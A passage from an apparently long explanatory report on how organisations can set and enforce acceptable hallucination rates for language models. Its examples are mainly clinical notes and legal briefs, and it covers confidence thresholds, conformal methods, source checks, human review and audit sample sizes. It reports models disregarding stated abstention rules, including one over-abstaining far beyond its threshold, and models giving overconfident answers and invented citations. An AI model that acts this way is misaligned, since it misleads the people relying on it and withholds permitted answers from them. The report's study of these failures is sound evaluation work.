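Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded less to the penalty. They raised it as high as 100, which corresponds to a threshold of about 99%, and the models still answered almost every question. Telling the models to use their own confidence when deciding whether to answer made hardly any difference.

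The researchers then applied the rule themselves, counting a model's answer only if its stated confidence was above the threshold. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, this raised the scores of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5-nano's average rose from −0.69 to almost zero, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17, on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. Yet all ten still scored below zero. Their stated confidence was too high, so even a correct rule let through too many wrong answers.

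The two studies used different questions and mostly different models, which may explain why the models in the first study responded more to the threshold. Prompt wording also matters. Moon (2026) tested 12 versions of four small open models on 500 factual questions in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*. Some prompts contained only the scoring rule, while others also told the model to reply with just its answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained.

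| Prompt | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 | *t* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| Rule and the added line | 93% | 91% | 92% |

If the models had followed the rule, they would not have abstained less at a higher threshold. The added line made them abstain on nearly everything, and the threshold made almost no difference. An operator who tested only the second prompt at *t* = 0.9 could easily mistake the 92% abstention rate for adherence to a strict limit.

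A model might fail to follow the rule because it does not know its chance of being right. Moon tested this by putting the chance in the prompt and asking the model whether to give its answer. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the small models averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better. But when they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention rate by only about 3 percentage points.

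Models can also be too cautious. Moon cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the stated threshold was only 10%. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) describes a way to estimate the threshold a model actually uses, by fitting a curve to the model's decisions and finding the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain. An operator could compare that estimate with the intended threshold.

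Given these results, it is risky to write a limit into a prompt and assume the model will keep to it. A separate program can instead decide which answers to release, if it has a good estimate of how likely each one is to be right.

### Does the overall rate track clinical risk?

A limit on the overall hallucination rate is simpler than separate limits by severity, but the overall rate may be the wrong thing to measure. Allaf and Ozcan tested this in an audit of orthodontic advice published in September 2026. They put 100 questions to five models without access to a search engine. Forty-five of the questions contained something invented. The invention was the subject of 20 of these questions. In the other 25, it was a detail in a realistic question, such as a nonexistent system of braces listed among real ones.

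They sorted the errors into three tiers by what a clinician who relied on them might do.

| Tier | Example of an error | Responses, out of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical (could change treatment) | Detailed advice on a treatment protocol that does not exist | 65 (13.0%) |
| Operational (could waste time or money) | Specifications for a nonexistent system of braces | 98 (19.6%) |
| Epistemic (makes checking harder) | A citation that no database contains | 420 (84.0%) |
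| Any hallucination | | 449 (89.8%) |

A response could fall into more than one tier. The overall figure of 89.8% includes 78 responses that counted as hallucinations only because a database lookup failed. Without them, the figure is 74.2%, still more than five times the rate of clinical errors.

| Model | Any hallucination | Clinical | Operational |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 10% | 17% |
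| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 11% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 15% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 13% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 16% | 23% |

Allaf and Ozcan conclude that the models rank differently by overall rate than by clinical rate. The only difference is that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 swap places, and they were just one response apart on the overall rate and two on the clinical rate. Each model answered each question only once, so another run could easily reverse the swap.

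The researchers put more weight on the gap between the best and worst models, which shrank from 27 percentage points for any hallucination to 6 for clinical errors. It shrank partly because clinical errors were rarer for every model. In relative terms the gap grew, since Llama had about 1.4 times as many responses with any hallucination as Opus but 1.6 times as many with clinical errors. The clinical counts are too small to separate any two models reliably, because with 100 questions the study had only a 56% chance of detecting a real 6-point difference.

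The audit therefore shows that the overall rate greatly exaggerates how often a response could change treatment. But it gives little reason to think that a clinic would choose the wrong model by using that rate.

The overall rate mostly reflected how the models cited sources. Llama gave 10.8 citations per response, and 49% of them were missing from the databases. Opus gave 3.0 per response, and 16% were missing from the databases. A clinic could greatly reduce the overall rate by removing all citations from the output, without making the advice any safer.

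Clinical errors occurred in 26.7% of responses to questions with an invented element and in 1.8% of the others. The scoring explains part of this difference, because a response could count as inventing a protocol only if the question contained something invented. The question set also had far more false premises than ordinary questions would, so neither 89.8% nor 13.0% is an estimate of how often these models go wrong in a real clinic.

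The clinical error rate also depends on which errors count as clinical. Allaf and Ozcan tried six definitions, which gave rates from 11.4% to 43.6%. Counting nonexistent devices as clinical errors, for example, raised the rate from 13.0% to 24.8%, so the same responses would meet a 15% limit under one definition and exceed it under the other. The researchers chose the definitions themselves, and no outside clinician rated the severity of individual responses. An organisation that sets limits by severity grade should agree on how the grades are defined before it sees the results.

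Errors in the lowest tier can still matter. As Allaf and Ozcan point out, an invented citation takes away the reader's means of checking the advice. In the clinic's calculation, this would increase the share of other errors that go unnoticed.

### What official frameworks require

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to manage risks throughout a system's life. Providers must keep the remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, at a level they judge acceptable. They must also test the system against measures and probability thresholds they set in advance.

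The article does not specify an acceptable error rate, but a provider must do more than choose a lenient limit. It must use design to eliminate or reduce the risks it identifies as far as is technically feasible, and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates. A general brainstorming aid is not high-risk. The list includes systems that help judges research the law, but not ordinary research tools for lawyers.

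ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices, defines risk as the combination of how likely harm is and how severe it would be. The manufacturer has to set the criteria for acceptable risk, because the standard doesn't specify a level. The manufacturer also has to estimate the risks, reduce them where necessary and evaluate what remains. If a remaining risk fails the criteria and further reduction isn't practicable, the manufacturer can examine whether the medical benefits outweigh it.

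An annex to the standard divides the probability of harm into the chance that a hazardous situation arises and the chance that it then leads to harm. The clinic's calculation does the same. The hazardous situation is a wrong note that nobody has caught, and the harm is to a patient who takes the wrong drug because of it.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines "risk tolerance" in its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) as an organisation's readiness to bear risk in order to achieve its objectives. NIST does not prescribe a level of tolerance, but it advises organisations to safely stop developing or using a system if its risks are unacceptable, until they can manage them.

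All three frameworks therefore describe how to set an acceptable error rate but do not specify one. An organisation can follow any of them properly and still set a limit that other people would reject.

### What an invented citation can cost

Court cases give some idea of the harm to consider when setting an acceptable error rate. National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a trademark dispute in New York in which 14 of the 60 cases cited in a lawyer's brief did not exist. When the court asked him to explain, his response contained another false citation, and a brief he filed later contained one more.

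In February 2026, the judge entered a default judgment against the lawyer's client, who lost without a decision on the merits. In October, she ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 to the attorney who had reported the false citations. According to *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* (Eslinger, 2026), the judge said he had given the "runaround" to the lawyers who tried to collect the money from him.

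Other lawyers have paid similar or smaller sums. A Canadian lawyer had to pay $31,150 in costs. Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) reports that an expert called this the highest such figure from any Canadian court or tribunal. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but imposed $3,000 sanctions on only two of them, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*. A Florida appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

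These sums come from cases in which somebody noticed the error, and the penalty depended partly on how the lawyer behaved, so they are not the average cost of an invented citation. The New York judge punished a lawyer who had repeatedly filed false citations and refused to check them. She did not object to the use of AI in legal research.

Even so, the sums help to show when checking is worthwhile. Suppose looking up a citation takes five minutes and the lawyer's time costs $400 an hour. Checking 60 citations would then take five hours and cost $2,000. That would be worthwhile if it removed about a 5% chance of a $38,878 fee award. If the client could also lose the case, checking would be worthwhile at a much lower chance.

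The New York lawyer had AI review his brief three times, but he never checked the citations himself. The judge held that he would have broken the rules just by submitting cases he had not read. For legal citations, then, the error limit applies to the brief after the lawyer has checked it. A model that invents some citations may still be useful for a first draft, but the same error rate is not acceptable in the brief filed with the court.

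### Who sets the limit, and who bears the errors?

One can object that an "acceptable" error rate may be acceptable only to the people who benefit. In the New York case, the lawyer decided how carefully to check the brief, and his client lost the lawsuit. A clinic that uses a model to write notes saves its staff time, while its patients bear most of the physical harm from wrong notes. NIST's definition of risk tolerance is open to this objection because it refers to the organisation's readiness to bear risk, although the framework also states that the remaining risk directly affects users and other people.

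The threshold set by the confidence rule can depend heavily on whose gains and losses are counted. Suppose a wrong dose costs a clinic 50 times what a right answer saves it, mainly through legal claims, but harms patients 1,000 times as much as a right answer helps them. The clinic's threshold would be 98%, and the patients' would be 99.9%. The clinic's threshold allows an error rate of up to 2% among the answers given, almost 20 times the rate allowed by the patients' threshold.

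One argument for setting an acceptable error rate is that anyone who uses a model without a limit has still accepted whatever rate the model has. In a clinic, patients can more easily challenge a published limit than an unstated one. Mistakes in notes that doctors write themselves also harm patients, so a clinic that refused to use any model that ever made an error could expose its patients to more errors.

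This is a good argument for having a limit, but it does not show that the clinic should set it alone. Patients could help grade how severe errors are, and the clinic could publish its limits and let patients opt out. Legal liability can also make the people who decide bear some of the consequences of errors, as it did when the New York lawyer had to pay.

Liability works best when somebody is likely to find the error. In court, the opposing side has a strong reason to look up every case in a brief. Usually nobody checks a patient's notes against what she said, so she may never discover why she received the wrong treatment. For a brainstorming aid, the objection matters little if the person who chooses to use it is also the one who benefits from it and suffers from its bad suggestions.

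Even a limit that patients helped to set can be unfair if it applies only to the average. Suppose a transcription system makes more errors on the accents of a tenth of a clinic's patients. Severe errors could affect 1 in 150 of their notes and only about 1 in 2,700 of everyone else's, and the clinic would still meet its overall limit of 1 in 1,000. To protect these patients, the clinic would have to apply the limit to each group separately and check enough notes from each.

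## How can a system be kept within that rate?

An organisation can keep a model within an acceptable error rate without improving the model, by choosing which answers to release. In selective answering, a program estimates how likely each answer is to be right. The system releases an answer if the estimate is above a threshold, and otherwise abstains or passes the request to a person.

Suppose a clinic tests a model on 1,000 questions with known answers and ranks the model's answers by score. The figures are invented.

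| Answers released | Wrong answers released | Error rate among released answers | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 120 | 12% | 0 |
| The 700 surest | 28 | 4% | 208 |
| The 400 surest | 4 | 1% | 484 |

As the threshold rises, the system withholds more right answers for each error it avoids. Cutting the number of answers given from 1,000 to 700 withholds about two right answers for each wrong one, while cutting it from 700 to 400 withholds more than eleven.

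The improvement comes entirely from the ranking. If the scores were unrelated to correctness, the 700 answers would contain about 84 errors, which is still 12%.

The clinic also has to count the mistakes of the staff who answer the remaining questions. If the staff get 2% wrong, the whole service makes 34 errors when the model answers 700 questions and 16 when it answers 400. But the remaining questions are likely to be hard for people too. If the staff get 10% wrong, the service makes 58 errors with 700 model answers and 64 with 400, so the stricter threshold increases errors. At three minutes a question, the stricter threshold also raises the staff's work from 15 hours to 30.

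### Where the scores come from

The simplest score is the probability that the model assigns to its own text. But a model can divide the probability of one answer among many wordings, such as "1995" and "It opened in 1995", so each wording can score low even when the model strongly favors that answer. An operator can also ask the model how confident it is, but Wang and Zhou's team found that the stated confidence was too high. A third option is to train a probe, like the ones in ARREST, to predict from the model's activations whether an answer is right. This requires access to the activations and answers that people have already marked as right or wrong.

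Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) proposed a score that ignores wording in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. Their method has three steps:

1. The program asks the model the same question several times, with the temperature high enough for the answers to vary.
2. A language model groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other.
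3. The program calculates how widely the answers are spread across the groups.

In its simplest form, the calculation is

semantic entropy = − sum over groups of *p* × log *p*

where *p* is the share of answers in a group. The table applies it to ten invented answers to the question of when the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame in Cleveland was built. The right answer is 1995.

| Ten answers | Semantic entropy (natural logarithm) |
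|---|---|
| All say 1995, in various wordings | 0 |
| Seven say 1995, three say 1986 | 0.61 |
| Each gives a different year | 2.30 |
| All say 1986 | 0 |

Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using open models such as Llama 2. In a random pair of one wrong and one right answer, the wrong one had the higher semantic entropy about 79% of the time. The figure was 69% for ordinary entropy, which treats each wording as a separate answer, and guessing would give 50%.

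Penny-Dimri and colleagues (2025) applied the method to questions from a British examination for obstetricians and gynaecologists, in *Reducing Large Language Model Safety Risks in Women's Health using Semantic Entropy*. The corresponding figure was 76%, compared with 62% for perplexity. However, the method successfully grouped answers by meaning in only 30% of cases. Medical answers are often long, and two may agree on the diagnosis but differ on the dose.

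These figures show that semantic entropy carries useful information, but a clinic can't read an error rate from them. The clinic has to rank its own answers, as in the table of 1,000 questions, and count the errors that remain at each threshold. It also needs more computing, since ten answers take roughly ten times as much as one.

### Errors that the model repeats

In the table above, ten answers of 1986 get the same score as ten answers of 1995 because semantic entropy measures whether the model is consistent, and a model can be consistently wrong. Farquhar and colleagues therefore limit their claim to errors that vary arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, excluding those that a model has learnt from false training data.

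The method catches errors such as a made-up birthday for a stranger, because a model with no information gives a different date each time. It misses popular misconceptions. It can also miss errors when the user's question mentions an invented test, since every attempt starts from the same false premise.

Models can even give a wrong answer with high certainty to a question they can answer correctly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) documents cases where this happened when the researchers changed the prompt slightly.

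In Naser's audit of references, repetition was also a useful sign that a reference was real, but about one in nine repeated references still matched nothing in the databases.

Asking several models helps only when their errors differ. ICT&Health's *Seven-AI voting system reduces medical hallucinations* describes a system from researchers at Binghamton that replaces a single model's answer with a consensus. If seven models were each wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, a majority would be wrong on only about 0.3% of questions. But models learn from much of the same text, so they can make the same errors. Some of Dasu's impossible coding requests fooled at least 16 of the 17 models, so a majority of any seven of those models would have voted for code that could not work.

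### Conformal methods

A score becomes more useful if the operator can attach a guarantee to the threshold. Conformal methods do this with a set of labelled cases, meaning cases for which somebody has determined whether the model's answer was right. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives a general version, which works as follows for selective answering:

1. The operator draws *n* requests at random from those that the system will face, runs the system on them, and has experts mark each answer.
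2. For each possible threshold, a program counts *e*, the number of wrong answers that the system would have released.
3. The program picks the lowest threshold at which (*e* + 1) / (*n* + 1) is no higher than *α*, the error rate that the operator will allow.
4. The operator fixes that threshold and uses it for new requests.

The expected share of new requests that receive a wrong answer is then at most *α*, provided the new requests are similar to the labelled ones. This guarantee holds for any model and any score, though a poor score makes the system abstain more.

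Suppose the clinic uses its 1,000 questions and sets *α* at 3%. Releasing the 700 surest answers gives (28 + 1) / 1,001, or 2.9%, which is low enough. With only 100 labelled cases and no errors, the formula gives 1/101, or just under 1%, so a clinic with 100 cases could guarantee a 0.5% limit only by declining every question.

The formula comes from adding the next request to the labelled cases, which makes *n* + 1 cases in all. If the new request is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to be any one of them, so its expected error is the average over the whole set. Because nobody knows yet whether the system will get the new request wrong, the formula counts it as an error, the worst case, which is why the numerator has a "+ 1".

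The 3% in this example is a share of all requests, including those on which the system abstains. The error rate among the 700 answers is 4%. A patient who receives an answer cares about the 4%, but the simple formula does not bound it. The formula requires that errors never increase as the threshold rises. The number of wrong answers released meets this condition, but the share of released answers that are wrong can increase.

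In *COIN*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) aim to limit the error rate among released answers. Their method calculates an upper confidence limit on that rate for each threshold and accepts a threshold only if the limit is low enough. They report that errors stayed within the chosen level on text and image tasks, even when labelled cases were scarce.

In the invented example, the 400 highest-confidence answers contained 4 errors, an observed rate of 1%. The one-sided 95% upper limit is about 2.3%, because a system with a higher true error rate could easily make only 4 errors by chance. The clinic could not yet claim to meet a 1% limit.

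Long answers need a different method, because a single score would mean rejecting a whole page for one doubtful sentence. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split each answer into claims and delete the least certain ones. They set the cutoff so that all the remaining claims are correct together with a chosen probability. They obtained guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original text. That is well below what a dosing tool needs, and deleting a claim can leave a summary incomplete.

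### What "similar" means, and what breaks it

This assumption is called exchangeability. It means that any order of the labelled and new cases is equally likely. Random sampling from the same stream of requests satisfies it. Researchers usually create it in tests by splitting one dataset at random, so a good result is weak evidence of how the system would perform in a hospital where next month's patients differ from last month's.

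Several ordinary events break the assumption:

- **The mix of requests changes.** Users may start to ask more often about things that do not exist, which raises the error rate although the model stays the same.
- **The labelled cases are too easy.** If experts drop every case on which they disagree, the calibration set contains fewer hard questions than the clinic does.
- **Users react to the system.** Someone who rewords a request until the system answers is searching for errors that score well.
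- **The labels are wrong.** If the experts fail to notice a repeated error, the program counts it as a success and sets the threshold too low.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average, not to each question or group of patients, so the operator may have to calibrate a separate threshold for each group.

A repeated error is less of a problem here than for the score alone. If the labelled cases contain confident errors in the usual proportion, and the experts recognise them, the program raises the threshold. When too many errors have top scores, no threshold is high enough and the system has to abstain on everything. The operator then needs a check that doesn't depend on the model's confidence.

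### Checking answers against sources

A source check compares what the model wrote with a document. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* describes one called SourceCheckup, which splits an answer into statements and compares each with the sources the model gave. Its developers used it to test five models on 1,200 medical questions, with more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Four of the models invented a significant proportion of their web addresses, but the fifth, which searched the web before answering, did not have this problem. Fan's team found, though, that a real source may still not support the claim.

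Clinical notes can be checked against the patient's own record. HLTH's *Stanford's VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) describes a system that retrieves relevant facts from the record and has a language model judge whether they support each statement in the note. The system's developers, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, reported in their preprint *VeriFact* (2025) that its verdicts matched the doctors' settled judgement up to 92.7% of the time. The highest agreement between two doctors was 88.5%.

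A checker can often agree with the doctors and still have a low catch rate, the share of errors that it finds. If 95% of statements are sound, a checker that approves everything agrees with the doctors 95% of the time but catches no errors. A clinic needs to know both the catch rate and how often the check rejects sound statements. If a check caught 80% of the 120 errors in the invented example and rejected 5% of the 880 right answers, the system would release 860 answers, of which 24 (2.8%) would be wrong.

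Simple, fast checks can still fail in unexpected ways. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* (Boulanger, 2026) describes MedROAD V3, which estimates whether a heart patient in intensive care is about to deteriorate. A language model writes a three-sentence summary of each warning, and a filter checks whether each number in the summary appears in the data the model received. If fewer than 90% of the numbers match, the system replaces the summary with a fixed template.

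The first version of the filter would have rejected both example texts Boulanger ran through it, although neither contained an invented number. It did not recognise the alert threshold as a supplied value, and it treated digits in the patient's code as medical measurements. Boulanger points out that a high rejection rate can mean either a bad model or a bad filter, and that annotated examples are needed to determine which.

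The corrected filter still compares only numbers, so it can miss errors in words. For example, an error elsewhere in the program labelled troponin, a marker of heart damage, as rising when it was falling. A summary that repeated this mistake with the right number would pass. Boulanger ran the safeguards on 180 generated summaries and found the safeguards "inert". He reports no hallucination rate because no clinician had judged the text.

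### The fall from 10% to 3% in MedROAD V2

Boulanger describes a much larger effect in his previous system, MedROAD V2, a medical record system with an assistant that ran on Claude. Making the assistant verify its clinical content by web search reportedly cut its overall hallucination rate from about 10% to about 3%, fabricated citations by 85% to 95%, and drug dosing errors by 50% to 60%.

The figures come from Boulanger's own 2026 article on MedROAD V2. His later paper repeats them without explaining how he obtained the rates before and after. It describes an evaluation in which two physicians assessed 50 cases and found that 4% of citations were hallucinated or incorrect. But 3% of 50 cases is 1.5 cases, so the overall rates probably weren't calculated from those cases.

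The rates for single types of error are also hard to reconcile with an overall rate of 10%. Without the web search, they were 10% to 30% for fabricated citations, 15% to 25% for dosing errors and 10% to 20% for errors in the details of guidelines. If at least 15% of answers contained a dosing error, the overall rate would be at least 15%. The figures must use different denominators, perhaps counting dosing errors as a share of statements about doses.

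The fall from 10% to 3% is therefore a developer's claim about one product, and another hospital could not use it as a catch rate for planning. Boulanger himself warns against assuming that the 3% also applies to MedROAD V3, which does not search the web. The study that added drug information to a prescription checker is better evidence for supplying sources, because its researchers tested the checker with and without that information on the same prescriptions.

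Web checking also made MedROAD V2 three to five times slower, so a reply that took two seconds would take six to ten. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, give a similar estimate for models that reason at length or carry out several steps. These models often produce two to four times as much text, and a reply can take five to ten seconds. They consider this unsuitable for high-volume tasks and recommend sending routine requests to a small, fast model. The delay hardly matters in a clinic that writes its notes after the patient leaves.

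### How well do people catch the errors?

Many organisations rely on a person to read the output before anyone acts on it. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. They gave 20 primary care doctors a simulated inbox with AI-written replies to patients, and planted errors in four of the drafts. The doctors missed about two thirds of the errors, and sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

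That is only one small simulation, and doctors may take more care with real patients. Still, a clinic that assumes its doctors catch 80% of errors should measure how many they catch.

Attention falls with time. In a 1948 experiment, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour.

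Attention also falls as errors become rarer. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The searchers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Reading a clinical note is a different task, but the result suggests that reviewers could miss a larger share of errors as a model improves. Suppose severe errors fall from 1 note in 200 to 1 in 1,000, and the share that doctors miss rises from 20% to 40%. The rate of unnoticed errors then falls from 1 note in 1,000 to 1 in 2,500, but it would have fallen to 1 in 5,000 if doctors had still missed only 20%.

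Automatic warnings have the same problem. When there are 120 errors per 1,000 answers, the check that catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of right answers is correct in about two thirds of its flags. With 10 errors per 1,000, it is correct in only about one in seven. According to studies that Boulanger cites, clinicians override between roughly half and 96% of warnings about medication safety. Grading the warnings so that only the most serious ones interrupt the doctor made doctors more likely to comply.

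Pairing a good doctor with a good model does not reliably produce better decisions. Artsi and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed cases with or without a language model. The model alone was right 90% of the time, but the physicians who used it were not significantly more accurate than those who didn't. They apparently had trouble telling when to trust it.

A clinic can make review easier by showing the relevant line of the transcript next to each statement, keeping sessions short, and asking doctors to confirm specific items such as drugs, doses and allergies. It should send reviewers a random sample of high-scoring answers as well as the low-scoring ones, because otherwise they would never see errors that had received high scores.

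Multiplying the miss rates of several checks gives their combined miss rate only if their misses are independent. If a program and a doctor each miss 20% of errors, independent misses would leave 4% uncaught. But both may miss the same plausible, fluent error, such as a false "no chest pain."

### How many outputs must somebody check?

To show that a system meets its limit, an organisation has experts check a random sample of outputs for errors. The sample has to consist of what users receive, after any abstention, source check or correction.

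If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of finding no errors in *n* independent outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For *p* = 1%, this falls below 5% at *n* = 299. So if experts check about 300 random outputs and find no errors, the organisation can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. For other low limits, the same confidence requires *n* to be about 3 divided by the limit.

A system can still pass if it makes an error, but the sample must be larger. The table shows the sample sizes needed to support a rate below 1%, again with 95% confidence.

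| Errors found | Outputs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The organisation has to pick a row before it starts. If it extends the sample every time it finds an error, or repeats the test until one sample has no errors, the 95% confidence level no longer applies. A system with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing the first test by luck, and about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten tests.

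Good systems will also often fail the small test. A system with a true rate of 0.5%, half the limit, would show at least one error in 299 outputs about 78% of the time. An organisation that expects a rate only slightly below its limit should plan for a much larger sample.

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reports that reviewers found hallucinated content in 50 of 1,469 responses from a system for African primary care clinics, a rate of 3.4% (95% confidence interval 2.5% to 4.5%). Because the interval extends to 4.5%, this result would satisfy a limit of 5% but would not establish a rate below 4%.

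These calculations assume that the experts find every error. If they catch 80%, a clean sample has to contain about 374 outputs instead of 299. If they catch a third, as the doctors in Biro's simulation did, it has to contain about 900.

The outputs must also be independent. Three hundred notes about 30 patients provide less evidence than 300 notes about 300 patients, because a misread abbreviation in one patient's record can cause errors in every note about her. Boulanger measured a similar effect in MedROAD V3's risk estimates, which the system updates every five minutes. When he accounted for repeated estimates from the same patient, the confidence intervals became 3.6 to 3.9 times as wide, so the data provided only as much evidence as roughly a fourteenth as many independent cases. Clinical notes are probably less repetitive, but a clinic can avoid the problem by sampling one note per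 patient.

### Why the test has to be repeated

A clean sample covers only one system and one set of users. A new model can behave differently under the same prompt, as GPT-5 did with invented medical details. A revised prompt changes both the errors and the scores. If the threshold stays the same, the system may release far more wrong answers or far fewer right ones.

Changes in the users can do the same even when the software is unchanged. The system for African clinics misread "FGC", which the clinicians used for "fair general condition", as "female genital circumcision". It also flagged an oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although the patient was in Nairobi, about 1,800 metres above sea level. Artsi and colleagues note that "OD" means "once daily" in Britain but "right eye" in North America. A test in one country would not show how often such errors occur in another.

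Boulanger examined what happens to a threshold over time, using conventional prediction models rather than a language model. He trained and calibrated the models on hospital admissions from 2008 to 2019, then applied them unchanged to admissions from 2020 to 2022. They ranked patients by risk as well as a version recalibrated on the new patients did, but their probabilities were off by about 1.9 percentage points on average. Recalibration reduced that error to almost zero. He concludes that a hospital can adopt the models but must reset the threshold on its own data. Similarly, in selective answering, a score may still rank the doubtful answers last even though the old threshold no longer gives the promised error rate.

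Between full tests, a clinic can monitor a small random sample of outputs. Suppose it checks 100 outputs a month against a limit of 1% and investigates whenever it finds four or more errors. If the true rate stays at 1%, the clinic will have a false alarm in about 2% of months. If the rate jumps to 5%, it has a 74% chance of noticing within a month and a 93% chance within two. A rise to 2% would trigger an investigation in only about 14% of months, so the clinic could exceed its limit for half a year without noticing.

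Complaints from users can reveal a new kind of error early, but they can't replace the sample, since people report only the errors they recognise. World Health Organization guidance, as Artsi and colleagues summarise it, calls for continuous monitoring, incident reporting, and a way to update or withdraw a model. The clinic should decide beforehand how to respond to an alarm. It could raise the threshold, return to the previous version, or send every request to a person until experts have checked a new sample.

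## How do the two remedies compare with managing the error rate?

Adversarial training and prompt refinement reduce a model's error rate. Managing the error rate means deciding how many errors an application can tolerate and which outputs people may use. Reducing errors and managing them can each be done without the other. For example, a clinic can set these limits for a model that nobody has improved.

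The approaches overlap on abstention. If a clinic trains or prompts a model to say "I don't know" when unsure, the model makes fewer false statements, but this is partly because it withholds answers, as a separate program with a threshold would.

| | Adversarial training | Prompt refinement | Managing the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it changes | The model's weights | The text the model receives | Which outputs people use, and how many errors they accept |
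| Who can apply it | Anyone with access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service | Anyone who can edit the prompt | The organisation that runs the application |
| Main costs | Finding failures, writing sound responses, retesting | Testing each new version | Labelled cases, reviewers' time, unanswered requests |
| Speed | Slow to prepare, but adds no delay to answers | Quick to change, but extra drafts delay answers | Slow to set up, and source checks and human review delay answers |
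| Unfamiliar inputs | May fail on new kinds of false premise | A general warning may help, but a hint about one fact will not | The old threshold may no longer work |
| What it can guarantee | Nothing | Nothing | An average error rate, if new requests resemble the labelled ones |

Only managing the error rate offers a guarantee, and even that depends on an assumption about future requests. It also takes work for as long as the system runs. Reviewers who check every answer have to read all 10,000 whether 1,000 or 100 of them are wrong.

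### Where the percentages in a 2026 review come from

Studies that test all three approaches on the same requests would make the choice easier. Chen's team compared prompts with fine-tuning on requests about drug names, but did not include human review. Without such studies, people may turn to reviews that collect figures from many separate studies.

Basu and Huynh (2026), in *Mitigating hallucinations in healthcare AI*, reviewed 44 studies and listed how much each strategy reduces hallucinations. Read as a ranking, the list would put human involvement far ahead of the other strategies, but the text of the review describes the same ranges differently.

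| Strategy | Reduction listed | What the range means in the text |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised training | 15–25% | Reduction from contrastive learning, compared with standard training |
| Self-reflection | 20–35% | Improvement in factual accuracy |
| Human involvement | 85–95% | Accuracy of the whole system |

Whether 85–95% is a reduction in errors or an accuracy rate greatly affects how much human involvement is needed. If a model gets 10% of answers wrong, an 85–95% reduction leaves 0.5–1.5% wrong, while 85–95% accuracy leaves 5–15% wrong, which might be no improvement.

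Human review can greatly reduce errors. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes from speech, cites an 88% fall in clinically significant errors, from 63.6% to 7.8%. But those notes were produced by speech recognition and started with a very high error rate. In Biro's simulation, doctors who read fluent replies to patients caught only about a third of the errors.

Self-reflection means prompting a model to criticise and revise its own work. One of the studies behind this category is by Ji, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Mitigating Hallucination in Large Language Models via Self-Reflection*. Their method has three steps:

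1. The model writes background knowledge for a medical question. A program scores it by adding up the log probabilities that the model gives to each piece of the text, after a prompt that asks for factual knowledge. If the score is too low, the model revises the text.
2. The model answers the question from this knowledge, and revises the answer if another score shows that the two don't fit together.
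3. A program checks whether the answer addresses the question. If it doesn't, the process starts again.

People then checked each sentence of the answers. The share of sentences that contradicted the reference sources or could not be verified against them fell from 8.69% to 7.38% for Vicuna, an open model, and from 8.06% to 6.33% for ChatGPT. These reductions, of about 15% and 21%, are at or below the bottom of the range in the review. Like perplexity, the score can favour a popular misconception.

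Later results are less encouraging. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on three sets of medical questions. Self-reflection raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point on one set and lowered it by about 2 points on another. On the third, GPT-4o lost 0.8 points and GPT-4o-mini stayed the same.

The range for training comes from contrastive learning, which teaches a model to tell true text from false. Sun, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Learning Reduces Hallucination in Conversations*, give an example about the footballer Thierry Henry. A program takes the true sentence "He was born and raised in Paris" and replaces "Paris" with "Montreal, Quebec, Canada". Training then minimises

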